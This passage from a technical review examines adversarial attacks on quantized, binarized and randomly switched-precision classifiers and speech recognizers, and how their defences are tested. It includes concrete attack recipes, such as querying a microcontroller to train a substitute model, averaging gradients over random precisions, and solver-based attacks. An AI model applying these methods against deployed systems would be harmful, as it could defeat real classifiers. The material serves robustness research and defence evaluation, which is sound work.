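Bernhard and colleagues attribute SPSA's advantage to its way of estimating gradients, which works on noisy functions. But SPSA also minimized the gap between logits, as Carlini–Wagner does, whereas BIM used cross-entropy loss, which stops working when a network is overconfident. The straight-through estimator doesn't explain why Carlini–Wagner beat BIM, because both attacks rely on it equally. Running BIM with a loss based on logits would show how much of SPSA's advantage comes from avoiding gradients. BIM's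 step size may also have held it back, because 100 steps of 0.0003 are only just enough to reach the limit.

### Transfer between bit widths

Bernhard and colleagues also tested each network's adversarial examples on the others. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent under BIM. Bit widths apply to both weights and activations.

| Source of the examples | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
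|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7 | 64 | 32 | 38 | 26 |
| 1 bit | 88 | 66 | 86 | 79 | 86 |
| 2 bits | 30 | 68 | 6 | 39 | 20 |

They call this transfer poor, and it is for the binarized network, whose adversarial examples barely affect the other networks and which is only slightly affected by examples made on them. But FGSM examples made on the full-precision network lowered the binarized network's accuracy to 58%, below the 66% it kept under FGSM with its own gradients. The binarized network therefore fails the transfer check for masked gradients.

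For the other bit widths, "poor" understates how well attacks transfer. An attacker using a 2-bit substitute lowers the 4-bit network's accuracy from 88% to 20%.

Bernhard and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses in transfer. The first, which they call quantization shift, is that rounding can map two different values to the same one and so cancel the attack. Suppose the attacker raises an input with weight 0.60 and lowers another with weight 0.55 by the same amount. The weighted sum rises slightly. After 2-bit rounding, both weights are 0.667 and the two changes cancel.

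The second is that the networks' gradients point in different directions. Their cosine similarities were close to 0, and closest for pairs that included the binarized network. But Bernhard and colleagues trained every network separately, and the gradients of separately trained full-precision networks can also point in different directions. Ravikumar and colleagues provide a rough control. Only 49% of their PGD examples transferred between full-precision copies of VGG-11 with different random starting weights. Those networks used batch normalization and were trained with the same optimizer as Bernhard's (Adam). In the table above, BIM examples from the full-precision network fool the 4-bit network on about 70% of the images it had classified correctly. The architectures and attacks differ, but some of the apparent protection could come from separate training.

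Ravikumar and colleagues made no general recommendation about rounding weights or activations because the trends they found depended too much on the dataset and architecture. Rounding the inputs to one or two bits had a clearer effect, making transferred attacks less successful, although examples built on a 2-bit-input model still transferred fairly well to other models.

### A substitute for a microcontroller

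Small devices often reveal only a label. For their 2026 attack on such a device, Huckelberry and colleagues assumed the attacker could bypass the camera, feed in digital images, and read the prediction from the device's output pins. The attacker does not know the architecture or weights, but knows that the network uses 8-bit integers. The attacker also has unlabelled images from the right distribution.

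The attack has three steps:

1. Send 50,000 training images to the device and record its labels.
2. Fine-tune a pretrained full-precision network on those labels for ten epochs.
3. Run FGSM or PGD on the substitute with a limit of 8/255, and transfer the results to the device's network.

The substitutes agreed with the CIFAR-10 network on 82.7–83.8% of inputs. PGD examples lowered the network's accuracy to 38.00%, and FGSM examples to 50.00%. Huckelberry and colleagues compared these results with figures from *David and Goliath* (2024), in which Costa and Pinto ran existing attacks on the same kind of network. The middle columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points, and the last gives the size of the pixel changes for the 8-bit network.

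| Attack | 8-bit | Full precision | Pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on a substitute | 47.3 | 44.6 | 0.03 |
| FGSM on a substitute | 35.3 | 33.7 | 0.03 |
| ZOO | 0.0 | 63.6 | 0.00 |
| Square, per-pixel limit | 5.2 | 82.2 | 0.01 |
| Square, Euclidean limit | 19.7 | 41.0 | 0.22 |
| Boundary Attack | 81.0 | 80.6 | 0.08 |
| GeoDA | 74.5 | 77.3 | 0.08 |

The substitute attack beats the best score-based attack on the 8-bit network by 27.6 points, but it does worse than most of the existing attacks on the full-precision network. It does almost the same damage to both networks, while the score-based attacks do much worse on the 8-bit version. These results don't support Huckelberry and colleagues' conclusion that the substitute attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware.

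They suspect masked gradients, which could explain ZOO's failure but not Square's, since Square uses no gradients. The output scores may be the problem, because an 8-bit score has at most 256 levels and a very confident prediction could stay at the top level even as the attack makes progress. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA, which ignore the scores, did about equal damage to both networks, though they needed larger changes on the 8-bit one. The size of the allowed changes also affects the main comparison, because the substitute attack could change each pixel by 0.03, three times as much as Square with a per-pixel limit.

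Huckelberry and colleagues treat exact gradients as unavailable for a quantized network, so they never run the most important comparison, white-box PGD with a straight-through estimator. That attack would probably have lowered accuracy much further, because Li and colleagues' comparable networks had near-zero accuracy under attack, and Rehman and Shafique found that 8-bit gradients closely match full-precision ones. The 38.00% is therefore an upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack, and probably a loose one. The experiment still shows that hiding a network's weights and scores gives little protection, at least from an attacker who has its training images.

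Collecting the labels for the substitute took 3.4 hours on the slowest board, compared with 67.8 hours for Square's queries on 1,000 images. At those rates, the substitute needs fewer queries than Square when attacking more than about 50 images.

It worked less well on Visual Wake Words, a test of whether a photo contains a person. The best version lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, whereas Square with a Euclidean limit lowered it by 26.4. The substitute was also weaker, reaching at most 72.0% accuracy compared with the target's 85.6%. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA had no effect, which Huckelberry and colleagues attribute to the simpler boundary between two classes. But they also had no effect on the full-precision network, so the attacks or their settings are a more likely cause than robustness in the model.

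### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch alters a small area of an image, with no limit on how much each pixel changes. Guesmi and colleagues (2025) built patches on full-precision networks and pasted them onto images given to quantized ones. One type, LAVAN, covered 6 by 6 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, or 3.5% of its area. It succeeded on 86.43% of images against a full-precision ResNet-56 and 73.08% against a 2-bit version.

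The headline figure of over 70% at 2 bits is for LAVAN on CIFAR-10. The success rate of GAP, another type of patch, fell from 95.71% in full precision to 48.90% at 2 bits on a VGG-16. On ImageNet, LAVAN's success rate on a ResNet-34 fell from 98.08% to 52.25%.

Some of these losses come from moving to a different network. A LAVAN patch built on a ResNet-20 succeeded on 84.17% of images on a full-precision ResNet-56 and on 75.21% on a 2-bit one. The change of architecture was the same in both cases, so 2-bit rounding lowered the success rate by only about 9 points.

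Patches probably survive quantization because they change pixel values so much. Rounding to a 2-bit grid may erase a change of 0.1, but it cannot erase one that turns a dark pixel white. In the activation maps that Guesmi and colleagues examined, the patch stood out clearly even at 2 bits. Their gradient measurements are weaker evidence, because at 2 bits the cosine similarity with the full-precision gradient was hardly higher for patches (0.103) than for small perturbations (0.079). Successful patches rule out using quantization alone against an attacker who can put a sticker on an object, but they do not refute a defence that claims robustness only to small changes.

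Guesmi and colleagues propose a defence called QADT-R. During training, it picks a bit width at random from 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2, generates patches at that precision, and adds noise to the gradients. At 2 bits, the LAVAN patch attack succeeded on 19.3% of CIFAR-10 images with QADT-R, compared with 39.7% with ordinary training on patches. For kinds of patch not used in training, the success rates were 21.0% with QADT-R and 65.3% with ordinary training on patches.

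None of these tests adapts the attack to QADT-R. An attacker who knew the defence would optimize a patch on the defended network, using straight-through gradients averaged over bit widths and positions. The reported results also conflict. At 2 bits on CIFAR-10, the complete defence lets through 31.3% of attacks in the ablation study but 19.3% elsewhere. It also gets worse with fewer bits in the ablation study, whereas the other results show it getting better.

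### Deliberately inexact multipliers

*Defensive Approximation* (Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues, 2020) keeps 32-bit numbers but multiplies them inexactly. Its circuit uses inexact adders to multiply the numbers' fractional parts. An exact adder takes two bits, A and B, and a carry from the previous position. The inexact one ignores the carry, outputs B as the sum and passes on A as the new carry, which is correct for four of the eight possible inputs. In 96% of random multiplications, the product was too large in absolute value. The network kept its trained weights, and its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell by only about one percentage point.

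The researchers first attacked the exact network and tried the results on the inexact one:

| Attack | MNIST, inexact | CIFAR-10, inexact | CIFAR-10, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 38% | 60% |
| PGD | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1% | 17% | 68% |

These success rates cover only examples that had already fooled the exact network. The attacker in this test does not know about the defence, so the attack is not adaptive. The low Carlini–Wagner figures are especially weak evidence of robustness, because that attack's examples lie so close to the decision boundary that few transferred even between the ordinary networks that Ravikumar and colleagues tested. PGD's success rate of 28–31% is more informative, and at that rate the inexact network is far from safe.

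Generating one white-box adversarial example took five to six days because the researchers had to simulate the circuit in software, so they ran only two attacks on a few images. Both still succeeded, but they had to change the images more. The Euclidean distance rose by an average of 1.23 for Carlini–Wagner and 5.12 for DeepFool. The smaller increase matters more because robustness depends on the nearest adversarial example.

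A faster 16-bit version made larger tests possible. *Defending with Errors* (Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracy on MNIST as high as 80% under FGSM and 85% under PGD with a limit of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing. PGD was also a weaker attack than FGSM on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at a limit of 0.06 was about 90% under PGD and 80% under FGSM. The defence therefore fails two of the checks for masked gradients.

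Guesmi and colleagues identified the cause themselves when they found that stacking inexact layers made many of the input gradients vanish. They present this as part of how the defence works. They also argue that the inexact network is harder to fool because it is more confident. On 74.5% of the MNIST images they examined, its probability for the correct class led by more than 0.8, compared with under 20% for the exact network. But scaling up the logits also raises confidence, without moving any decision boundary. The inexact network's products are nearly always too large, which could have a similar effect. If so, the rescaling that broke Gupta and Ajanthan's binarized networks might work here too.

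In *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, Siddique and Hoque (2021) dispute the claim that inexact arithmetic protects networks in general. They point out that some approximation errors disappear as they pass through the layers while others persist, so the effect on an attack may vary.

A fair test of Defensive Approximation would use the inexact circuit in the forward pass and the gradient of exact multiplication in the backward pass, and would rescale the logits. Exact multiplication is a natural substitute because the circuit approximates it, and each step would need only one slow forward pass. Faster simulation should make this practical. *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (2024) describes a framework for attacking inexact networks as large as ResNet-50 in a reasonable time.

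## Attacking ensembles and random switching of precision

Adversarial examples made at one bit width are often less effective at another, as Bernhard and colleagues found for separately trained networks. Some defences try to exploit this by using several precisions. In a voting ensemble, every network classifies every input, so the attacker has to fool enough of them to change the vote. With random switching, a single version classifies each input, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which one. An attacker can respond to both defences by attacking all the versions at once.

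### Three networks that vote

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) combines one full-precision network with two low-precision ones. The design is based on the view that low-precision networks resist attacks better but make more mistakes on clean images, and it aims to be both robust and accurate. In the CIFAR-10 version, one low-precision network has 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and the other uses 2 bits for both. The three networks start training from different random weights so that they will make different mistakes. The ensemble predicts the class that gets the most votes from the three. It needs less than 25% more computation and memory than the full-precision network alone.

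Sen and colleagues set a perturbation limit of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, and ran BIM and PGD for 40 steps of 0.01. The Carlini–Wagner attack had no limit and ran for 50 iterations. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Network | Clean | Carlini–Wagner | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Average of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74.54 | 13.38 | 10.28 | 11.97 | 10.69 | 11.58 |
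| EMPIR | 72.56 | 48.51 | 20.45 | 24.59 | 13.55 | 26.78 |

The headline result is that average accuracy across the attacks rises from 11.58% to 26.78%, but an attacker can choose the attack that works best. Under PGD, the most damaging attack on the ensemble, accuracy rises only from 10.69% to 13.55%. More than half of the gain in the average comes from Carlini–Wagner. That attack had no limit on how much it could change the image, so the 48.51% accuracy under it measures only how often the attack failed.

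Average accuracy can rise while worst-case accuracy falls. When Sen and colleagues built their MNIST ensemble from networks trained on FGSM examples, its average accuracy rose from 47.48% to 51.21%, but its accuracy under PGD fell from 17.51% to 5.17%.

The undefended network's results also show that the attack was too weak to measure a defence. Gupta and Ajanthan's PGD reduced full-precision CIFAR-10 networks to almost 0% accuracy at less than a third of this limit, yet here the undefended network kept 10.69% under PGD and slightly less under FGSM. Random guessing, which would give 10% on CIFAR-10's ten classes, can't be the whole explanation, because the undefended ImageNet network also kept about 10% with 1,000 classes. Perhaps the attacks pushed each image away from the network's own prediction instead of the true label, which could turn some wrong answers into right ones.

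The ensemble's gradient was also flawed, because Sen and colleagues averaged it only over the networks that had voted for the winning class. If the attack has fooled one network and the other two still vote for the correct class, the gradient leaves out the fooled network. That network may then return to the correct answer while the attack works on the other two.

It is also unclear how much the low precision contributed. On MNIST under FGSM, a single full-precision network kept 14.32% accuracy and an ensemble of three full-precision networks kept 31%, so voting alone accounts for some of the gain. Replacing the full-precision network in the mixed ensemble with a low-precision one lowered accuracy from 67.06% to 56.9%. It should have raised accuracy if the low-precision networks were the source of the robustness.

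### Attacking the average instead of the vote

When Tramèr and colleagues re-examined EMPIR, they found that its code already approximated the gradients of the rounding steps, so they concentrated on the loss. They averaged the three networks' probabilities for each class and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of that average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. The original PGD attack, despite its larger limit, had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 12% of the images.

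Tramèr and colleagues knew that this loss was not "consistent", meaning that a higher loss does not always bring the attack closer to success. The ensemble counts votes, but the loss averages probabilities. With two classes, the two can disagree in either direction:

| Probability of the correct class | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.37 | Correct, 2 to 1 |
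| Second case | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.63 | Wrong, 2 to 1 |

In the first case, the attack has fooled the average but not the ensemble. In the second, it has fooled the ensemble although the loss is lower.

The attack probably worked anyway because PGD keeps raising the loss after the averaged prediction becomes wrong, and a high enough loss means that all three networks are wrong. If even one network gives the correct class a probability of 1, the average probability for that class is at least 1/3 and the loss is at most 1.10. Once the loss exceeds 3.40, the average is below 1/30, so the three networks' probabilities for the correct class add up to less than 0.1. With ten classes, a network's top class must have a probability of at least 0.1, so none of the three can be predicting the correct class. The three networks learned the same task from the same data, which makes it more likely that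 one perturbation can fool them all.

Tramèr and colleagues changed both the loss and the number of steps, so it is unclear which change mattered more. The original 40 steps of 0.01 could already cross the permitted range twice, which suggests the loss mattered more. They leave as an exercise whether one of the three networks is weaker than the others, and whether a consistent loss would lower accuracy to 0%.

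Other ways of making an ensemble's members differ did no better. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked an ensemble of full-precision networks trained to disagree, and reduced its accuracy from 48.4% to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.01. They attacked another ensemble in which each network learned a slightly different task, and reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 57% to under 5% at a limit of 0.031.

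### Binary weights drawn at random

Unlike an ensemble that votes, a random defence can answer differently each time it sees the same input, and this can make it look much stronger under an ordinary attack. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* gives an early example, in which Galloway and colleagues used each real-valued weight in one layer to set the probability of its binary value. A weight of 0.2, for instance, became +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The network drew these values again on every forward pass, including at test time.

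They then ran a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST. After 100 steps, the random network with 64 filters in its first layer kept 71% accuracy, while a fixed binary network of the same size kept 7%. After 1,000 steps, the random network kept 38%, and the best fixed one kept 19%.

Galloway and colleagues explain that the attacker faces a different network at every step, so a direction that helps at one step may not help at the next. This explains why the attack worked poorly, but it doesn't show that adversarial examples were rare. The attack again had no limit on the size of the change, so both figures measure only how often it failed. The drop between 100 and 1,000 steps suggests that the attack was still making progress. Over many small steps, some of the randomness averages out even if the attacker draws the weights only once per step.

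The random weights made the networks less robust to transferred examples. Among the largest networks with PGD training, the random one kept 77.9% accuracy under a transferred FGSM attack, compared with 96.4% for the fixed binary one.

The standard way to attack a random defence is now to average the gradient over several draws before each step, but Galloway and colleagues did not do this.

### Expectation over transformation

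EOT estimates the gradient of the expected loss. The attacker makes n independent draws r₁ to rₙ of the defence's randomness, computes the gradient for each, and takes the mean:

g = (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓL(f with draw rᵢ, x)

Suppose a defence picks 4, 6 or 8 bits with equal probability, and an attacker can change three pixels by up to ε each. These are the gradients of the loss with respect to the three pixels:

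- 4 bits: (0.5, 0.5, −0.2)
- 6 bits: (0.5, −0.2, 0.5)
- 8 bits: (−0.2, 0.5, 0.5)

Their mean is about 0.27 for every pixel, so an EOT attacker increases all three. The next table shows how much each possible step raises the loss, in multiples of ε.

| Gradient used for the step | At 4 bits | At 6 bits | At 8 bits | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.27 |
| 6 bits | −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.27 |
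| 8 bits | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| Mean gradient | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If fooling the network takes a rise of 0.7, a step based on one bit width fools only that version, but the averaged step fools all three. Poor transfer between precisions therefore doesn't rule out a single change that fools every precision.

The attacker has to average over all the defence's random behaviour. Athalye and colleagues examined a defence that randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros, in one of about 12,500 possible combinations. Its designers had attacked a small, fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the smaller attack had overfitted to its fixed set, and they bypassed the defence by running EOT over all the combinations. A defence that switches between a few precisions is easier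 to attack, because the attacker can include every precision in the average. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) points out that the attacker can compute the expectation exactly when the defence chooses at random from a finite set of models.

### When averaging is not enough

Averaging gradients does not help if each one is wrong. A defence called BaRT applies a long series of random image transformations, and its designers reported 24 times the accuracy of adversarial training under attack. Their attack used approximate gradients because many of the transformations were not differentiable. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) shows that this approximation was ineffective and uses exact gradients for a stronger attack. Against a defence with random precision, the attacker needs a good differentiable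 approximation of the rounding at every bit width, and may also have to rescale the logits.

The strength of the attack also depends on whether it averages the versions' losses or their probabilities. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a large loss on one version can dominate the mean. With three versions and two classes, losses of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 have a mean of 3.4 even though only one version is wrong. If each loss is 1.5, all three versions are wrong but the mean is only 1.5. Averaging the probabilities before computing the loss correctly ranks the second case as the more successful attack, because the correct class has a mean probability of 0.22, compared with 0.60 in the first. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* describes an attack that averages probabilities as stronger than one that averages losses.

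Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found problems with averaged gradients and designed an alternative called ARC. In its simplest form, for linear classifiers, the attack takes the members of the ensemble one at a time:

1. Add a push in the direction that best fools the current member, large enough to fool it if its boundary is within reach.
2. Rescale the total change to the permitted size.
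3. Keep the new change unless it raises the average accuracy of the ensemble.

A later version, ARC-R, outperformed averaged versions of FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner against random ensembles for CIFAR-10. A defence that survives PGD with averaged gradients may therefore fail against an attack designed for random choices.

### Random precision switching

*2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proposed the best-documented defence of this kind and a chip design to run it. The device stores one network. For each input it picks a bit width at random, by default from 4 to 16, and rounds both weights and activations to that width. Each training step also picks a random width and uses it to generate adversarial examples with seven-step PGD, then to update the weights. Each width has its own batch-normalization statistics. *Double-Win Quant* (2021), by an overlapping team, combines random-precision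 training and inference in the same way.

Both papers start from the observation that adversarial examples transfer poorly between precisions of one adversarially trained network. The versions share their weights, so separate training can't explain the poor transfer, though it could in Bernhard and colleagues' experiment. Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference in rounding noise protects the network from the perturbation.

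But they also report that transfer was poor no matter how far apart the two precisions were, which rounding alone does not easily explain. At 15 and 16 bits, neighbouring values are about 1/33,000 and 1/66,000 of the range apart, so the two versions should behave almost identically. Rehman and Shafique's attacks, by contrast, transferred almost perfectly between 8-bit and full-precision networks.

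The separate normalization statistics could be part of the explanation for the complete defence. Fu and colleagues added them partly to widen the gap between precisions, and their training scheme did widen it, especially at the higher precisions, where rounding has the least effect. A full-precision network that switches only its normalization statistics would be a useful control.

The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a PreActResNet-18, in percent, at a limit of 8/255. Both networks had PGD adversarial training.

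| Attack | Full precision | Random precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.02 | 82.16 |
| PGD, 20 steps, one random precision | 51.17 | 65.15 |
| PGD, 20 steps, all precisions averaged | 51.17 | 60.14 |
| PGD, 100 steps, all precisions averaged | 50.93 | 60.08 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 57.88 | 71.44 |
| Bandits (black-box) | 59.75 | 71.75 |
| AutoAttack | 47.18 | 54.56 |

(The full-precision network has nothing to average, so its figures in those rows are for ordinary PGD.)

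In the first PGD test, the attacker picked one of the 13 precisions at random, so had a 1 in 13 chance of matching the defence. Fu and colleagues also tested an attack called E-PGD, which averages the outputs at all the precisions. It lowered accuracy by another 5 points, to 60.14%, and running it for 100 steps did no more damage than 20. Random precision was still 9 points more accurate than full precision. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under E-PGD was 37.58%, compared with 27.97% for full precision.

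That is better evidence than most defences of this kind have, but a stronger attack in the paper, AutoAttack, lowered accuracy to 54.56% and cut the lead to 7.4 points, apparently without averaging over precisions. Fu and colleagues don't report a test that combines AutoAttack with averaging, such as running its gradient attacks on the averaged network. That test would probably shrink the lead further, though some of it might remain.

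They cite the defence's success against Bandits, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, as a sign that the defence doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients. But their results at a higher limit suggest that it does. When they raised the limit from 8/255 to 12/255, the full-precision network's accuracy under Bandits fell from 59.75% to 46.04%, but the random one's fell only from 71.75% to 70.52%. Under AutoAttack, the same increase lowered the random network's accuracy by almost 19 points. Bandits compares the outputs for slightly different inputs, and a change of precision between two queries can hide the difference it measures. Boytsov and colleagues hindered the Square attack in a similar way by choosing randomly between models.

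Random defences also make it harder to count successes. Suppose an altered image fools the network at 5 of the 13 precisions. The network's expected accuracy on that image is 62%, but an attacker who can submit the image four times has an 86% chance of at least one success. AutoAttack runs several attacks in turn and needs only one to succeed, so some of its advantage over E-PGD may come from extra random draws of the precision. A tester can avoid this by running each finished adversarial example at all 13 precisions and reporting the mean accuracy.

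Nobody appears to have published an independent re-test of either defence with an averaging attacker. Guesmi and colleagues tested *Double-Win Quant* in their 2025 work on adversarial patches. Their patches succeeded on 87.9% of CIFAR-10 images at 32 bits and 76.4% at 2 bits, much more often than against networks trained on patches. But the paper reports each bit width separately, so these figures do not measure the benefit of random switching.

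### Random precision in speech recognition

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) applies random switching to speech recognition. The defence needs no retraining and picks at random from three floating-point formats, FP32 (32-bit), FP16 and BF16 (both 16-bit). Even BF16, the coarsest of the three, rounds a number by at most about 0.4%.

Switching precision usually has little effect on how accurately a model transcribes clean speech. One model got 2.04% or 2.05% of words wrong in every format. Pizarro and colleagues call the differences negligible, but one of their models, a recurrent model trained in FP16, got 2.92% of words wrong in that format, 5.75% in BF16 and 3.84% with random switching.

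The attacks search for the smallest or least audible change that makes the system transcribe a sentence of the attacker's choice. The resulting examples are likely to be as fragile as the Carlini–Wagner examples that Ravikumar and colleagues tested, few of which transferred even between full-precision networks. A small numerical change to the system could therefore defeat an ordinary attack but offer little protection against an attacker who expects it.

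Pizarro and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, which minimizes the size of the change plus the mean loss at the three precisions. An attacker can also use it against their detector, which transcribes the recording at all three precisions and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. The attacker can't differentiate that comparison but doesn't need to, because the transcripts are identical if the model produces the target sentence at all three precisions.

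Their stronger defence adds a second detector, which measures how uncertain the model is about each piece of text. They report that adaptive attackers then had to add clearly audible noise. Since this uncertainty score is differentiable, a full test should include it in the attacker's loss along with the averaged transcription loss.

This kind of joint attack worked well against an earlier defence for speech recognition, which cut each recording at a random point and compared the transcript of the first part with the transcript of the whole. Tramèr and colleagues optimized their attack simultaneously for cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through. It always produced the target sentence and fooled the detector. The median size of the largest change to the recording rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

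### The dispute over EOT

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, argue that EOT is a kind of transfer attack. It optimizes the change to the image against the average of many draws, but the defence then classifies the image with a single new draw, which is a different function.

Liu and Wei studied diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove both the noise and any adversarial change before classification. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one such defence kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. When the attack and the test used the same random numbers, accuracy fell to 23.7%. Attack directions computed for two different draws had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.08. EOT raised the similarity with the best direction for a known draw to only 0.17. They conclude that most of the apparent robustness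 is gradient masking caused by randomness, and that EOT does not remove the masking.

The same gap appears in the three-pixel example, where the averaged step raises the loss by 0.8 but an attacker who knows the bit width can raise it by 1.2.

A real attacker may not know which bit width the defence will use, however. Guessing among the three gains only 0.27 on average, so the averaged step is the best choice available. The usual definition of an adaptive attacker lets a defence keep this secret. If the defence draws its random numbers after the input arrives, the relevant measure is its expected accuracy, which EOT attacks directly. By this standard, the 23.7% is too pessimistic, because the attack used information that a real attacker would not have.

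The 59.3% could still be too high. Liu and Wei expect that averaging over many more draws would make the attack stronger. They also cite an earlier re-evaluation of a diffusion defence, in which accuracy under EOT with full gradients was about 46.84%, compared with the 70.64% its designers had reported. They acknowledge that EOT improves on the gradient from a single draw, and that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness.

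With only 13 precisions, a tester can attack each one separately, with the attacker knowing which one the defence will use, to measure how much robustness remains without secrecy. Attacking the average shows how much secrecy adds. Fu and colleagues found that networks trained and attacked at the same low precision were notably less robust, so at those precisions the defence depends on keeping the choice unpredictable. Their chip also runs faster at lower precisions, so its response time could reveal which precision it has just used. That would help an attacker if the device kept the same precision for the next input, or if its random numbers were predictable.

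## Finding exact answers by search and proof

Attacks can refute a claim of robustness but cannot prove one, because a test checks only particular inputs, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out. A proof covers every input within the limit, and verifiers usually look for one by searching for a counterexample, which would be an adversarial example. If they rule out every possibility, the network is robust for that image and limit.

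The flat steps that spoil gradients help with this kind of search. A binary neuron is either on or off, so a tester can describe a binarized network as a set of logical constraints. A program called a solver can then decide whether any combination of values satisfies them all.

### One binary neuron, solved by hand

Take a neuron with three inputs, each 0 or 1, and weights of +1, −1 and +1. It outputs y = 1 if x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 ≥ 0, and y = 0 otherwise. Writing ¬x₂ ("not x₂") for 1 − x₂ turns the rule into a count:

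y = 1 exactly when x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2

*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is on if at least two of three statements are true: x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0, x₃ is 1. This kind of condition is called a cardinality constraint.

Suppose the input is (1, 0, 1), so all three statements are true and y = 1. To find out whether changing one input can switch the neuron off, a solver assumes that it can and works through the consequences:

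1. If y = 0, at most one statement is true.
2. Try x₁ = 1. The other two statements must be false, so x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. That takes two changes, one too many.
3. Try x₁ = 0. That uses up the one change, so x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. Two statements are then true, which contradicts step 1.

Both branches fail, so there is no adversarial example. If the attacker could make two changes, step 2 would succeed and give the input (1, 1, 0).

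Checking all four permitted inputs would be just as quick here. But if an attacker can move each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit up or down by one level, there are about 10³⁷⁴ possible images. Solvers avoid checking them all by turning each dead end into a new constraint that rules out many other combinations. However, Goyal and Dutta (2026) prove in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that deciding whether a binarized network can produce a given output is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

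The problem can be easy when the attacker is more restricted. Goyal and Dutta consider an attacker who covers a rectangle of the image with a single colour. As the colour varies, each first-layer neuron switches at most once, and later layers can change only when a first-layer neuron does. With 500 neurons in the first layer, a tester needs to try at most 501 colours for each position of the rectangle. If the attacker can choose the colour of each covered pixel separately, the problem is NP-complete again.

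### Attacking with an integer program

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, wrote the attack itself as an integer program. It has a continuous variable for the change to each pixel, between −ε and ε, and a variable h for each hidden neuron, which must be 0 or 1. The solver maximizes the target class's logit minus the predicted class's logit. If a neuron's weighted sum a must lie between L (negative) and U (positive), two constraints connect it to h:

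a ≤ U·h  and  a ≥ L·(1 − h)

With L = −10 and U = 10, a sum of 3 forces h to be 1, and a sum of −3 forces it to be 0. The program therefore represents the jump exactly and needs no gradient.

If the solver finishes and the best difference is negative, no permitted change can raise the target class's score above the correct class's. Khalil and colleagues targeted only the runner-up class, so proving robustness would require a separate run for every other wrong class.

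The method soon became too slow. At a limit of 0.01, the solver took an average of 27 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and 777 seconds with 200 neurons per layer. At larger limits, most runs timed out. (The paper gives the time limit as 3 minutes in one place and 1,800 seconds in another.)

Their faster method, IProp, solves one layer at a time, starting from the output:

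1. Work out which pattern of on and off neurons in the last hidden layer would most favour the target class.
2. Keep the neurons that already match this pattern, and pick a few more to switch.
3. Find a pattern in the layer below that produces as many of these values as possible, and repeat down to the first layer.
4. Find a change to the image, within the limit, that comes as close as possible to the first layer's pattern.
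5. Run the changed image through the real network, and keep the change if it helps the target class. Then return to step 2.

A small change to the image can rarely produce the whole ideal pattern, so it is important to switch only a few neurons at a time. Solving each layer's problem usually takes a few seconds.

Khalil and colleagues tested 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photos. Their networks had two to five hidden layers and at most 1,000 hidden neurons. IProp fooled nearly all of these networks more often than repeated FGSM did, and on the smallest ones it came close to the exact optimum. FGSM had mostly stopped improving after 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later. Starting IProp from the result of a five-second FGSM attack could make it much more successful. The paper gives the success rates only in charts.

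FGSM likely did worse in this test because it relied on a smooth stand-in for the sign function. The stand-in's outputs looked very different from the real network's when Khalil and colleagues plotted both. They may also have used the stand-in on the forward pass, which weakens an attack. Saturated probabilities don't explain the result, because FGSM also maximized the difference between logits. Gupta and Ajanthan's rescaled PGD later beat a combinatorial attack on a small MNIST network, so IProp's advantage over a well-built gradient attack may be small.

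### Exact verification of binarized networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, made verification fast enough to run on a whole test set. Their solver handles cardinality constraints directly, without translating each one into many simpler clauses. They also trained their networks to be easy to verify, with mostly zero weights and low thresholds in the constraints, so a few inputs often determine a neuron's output.

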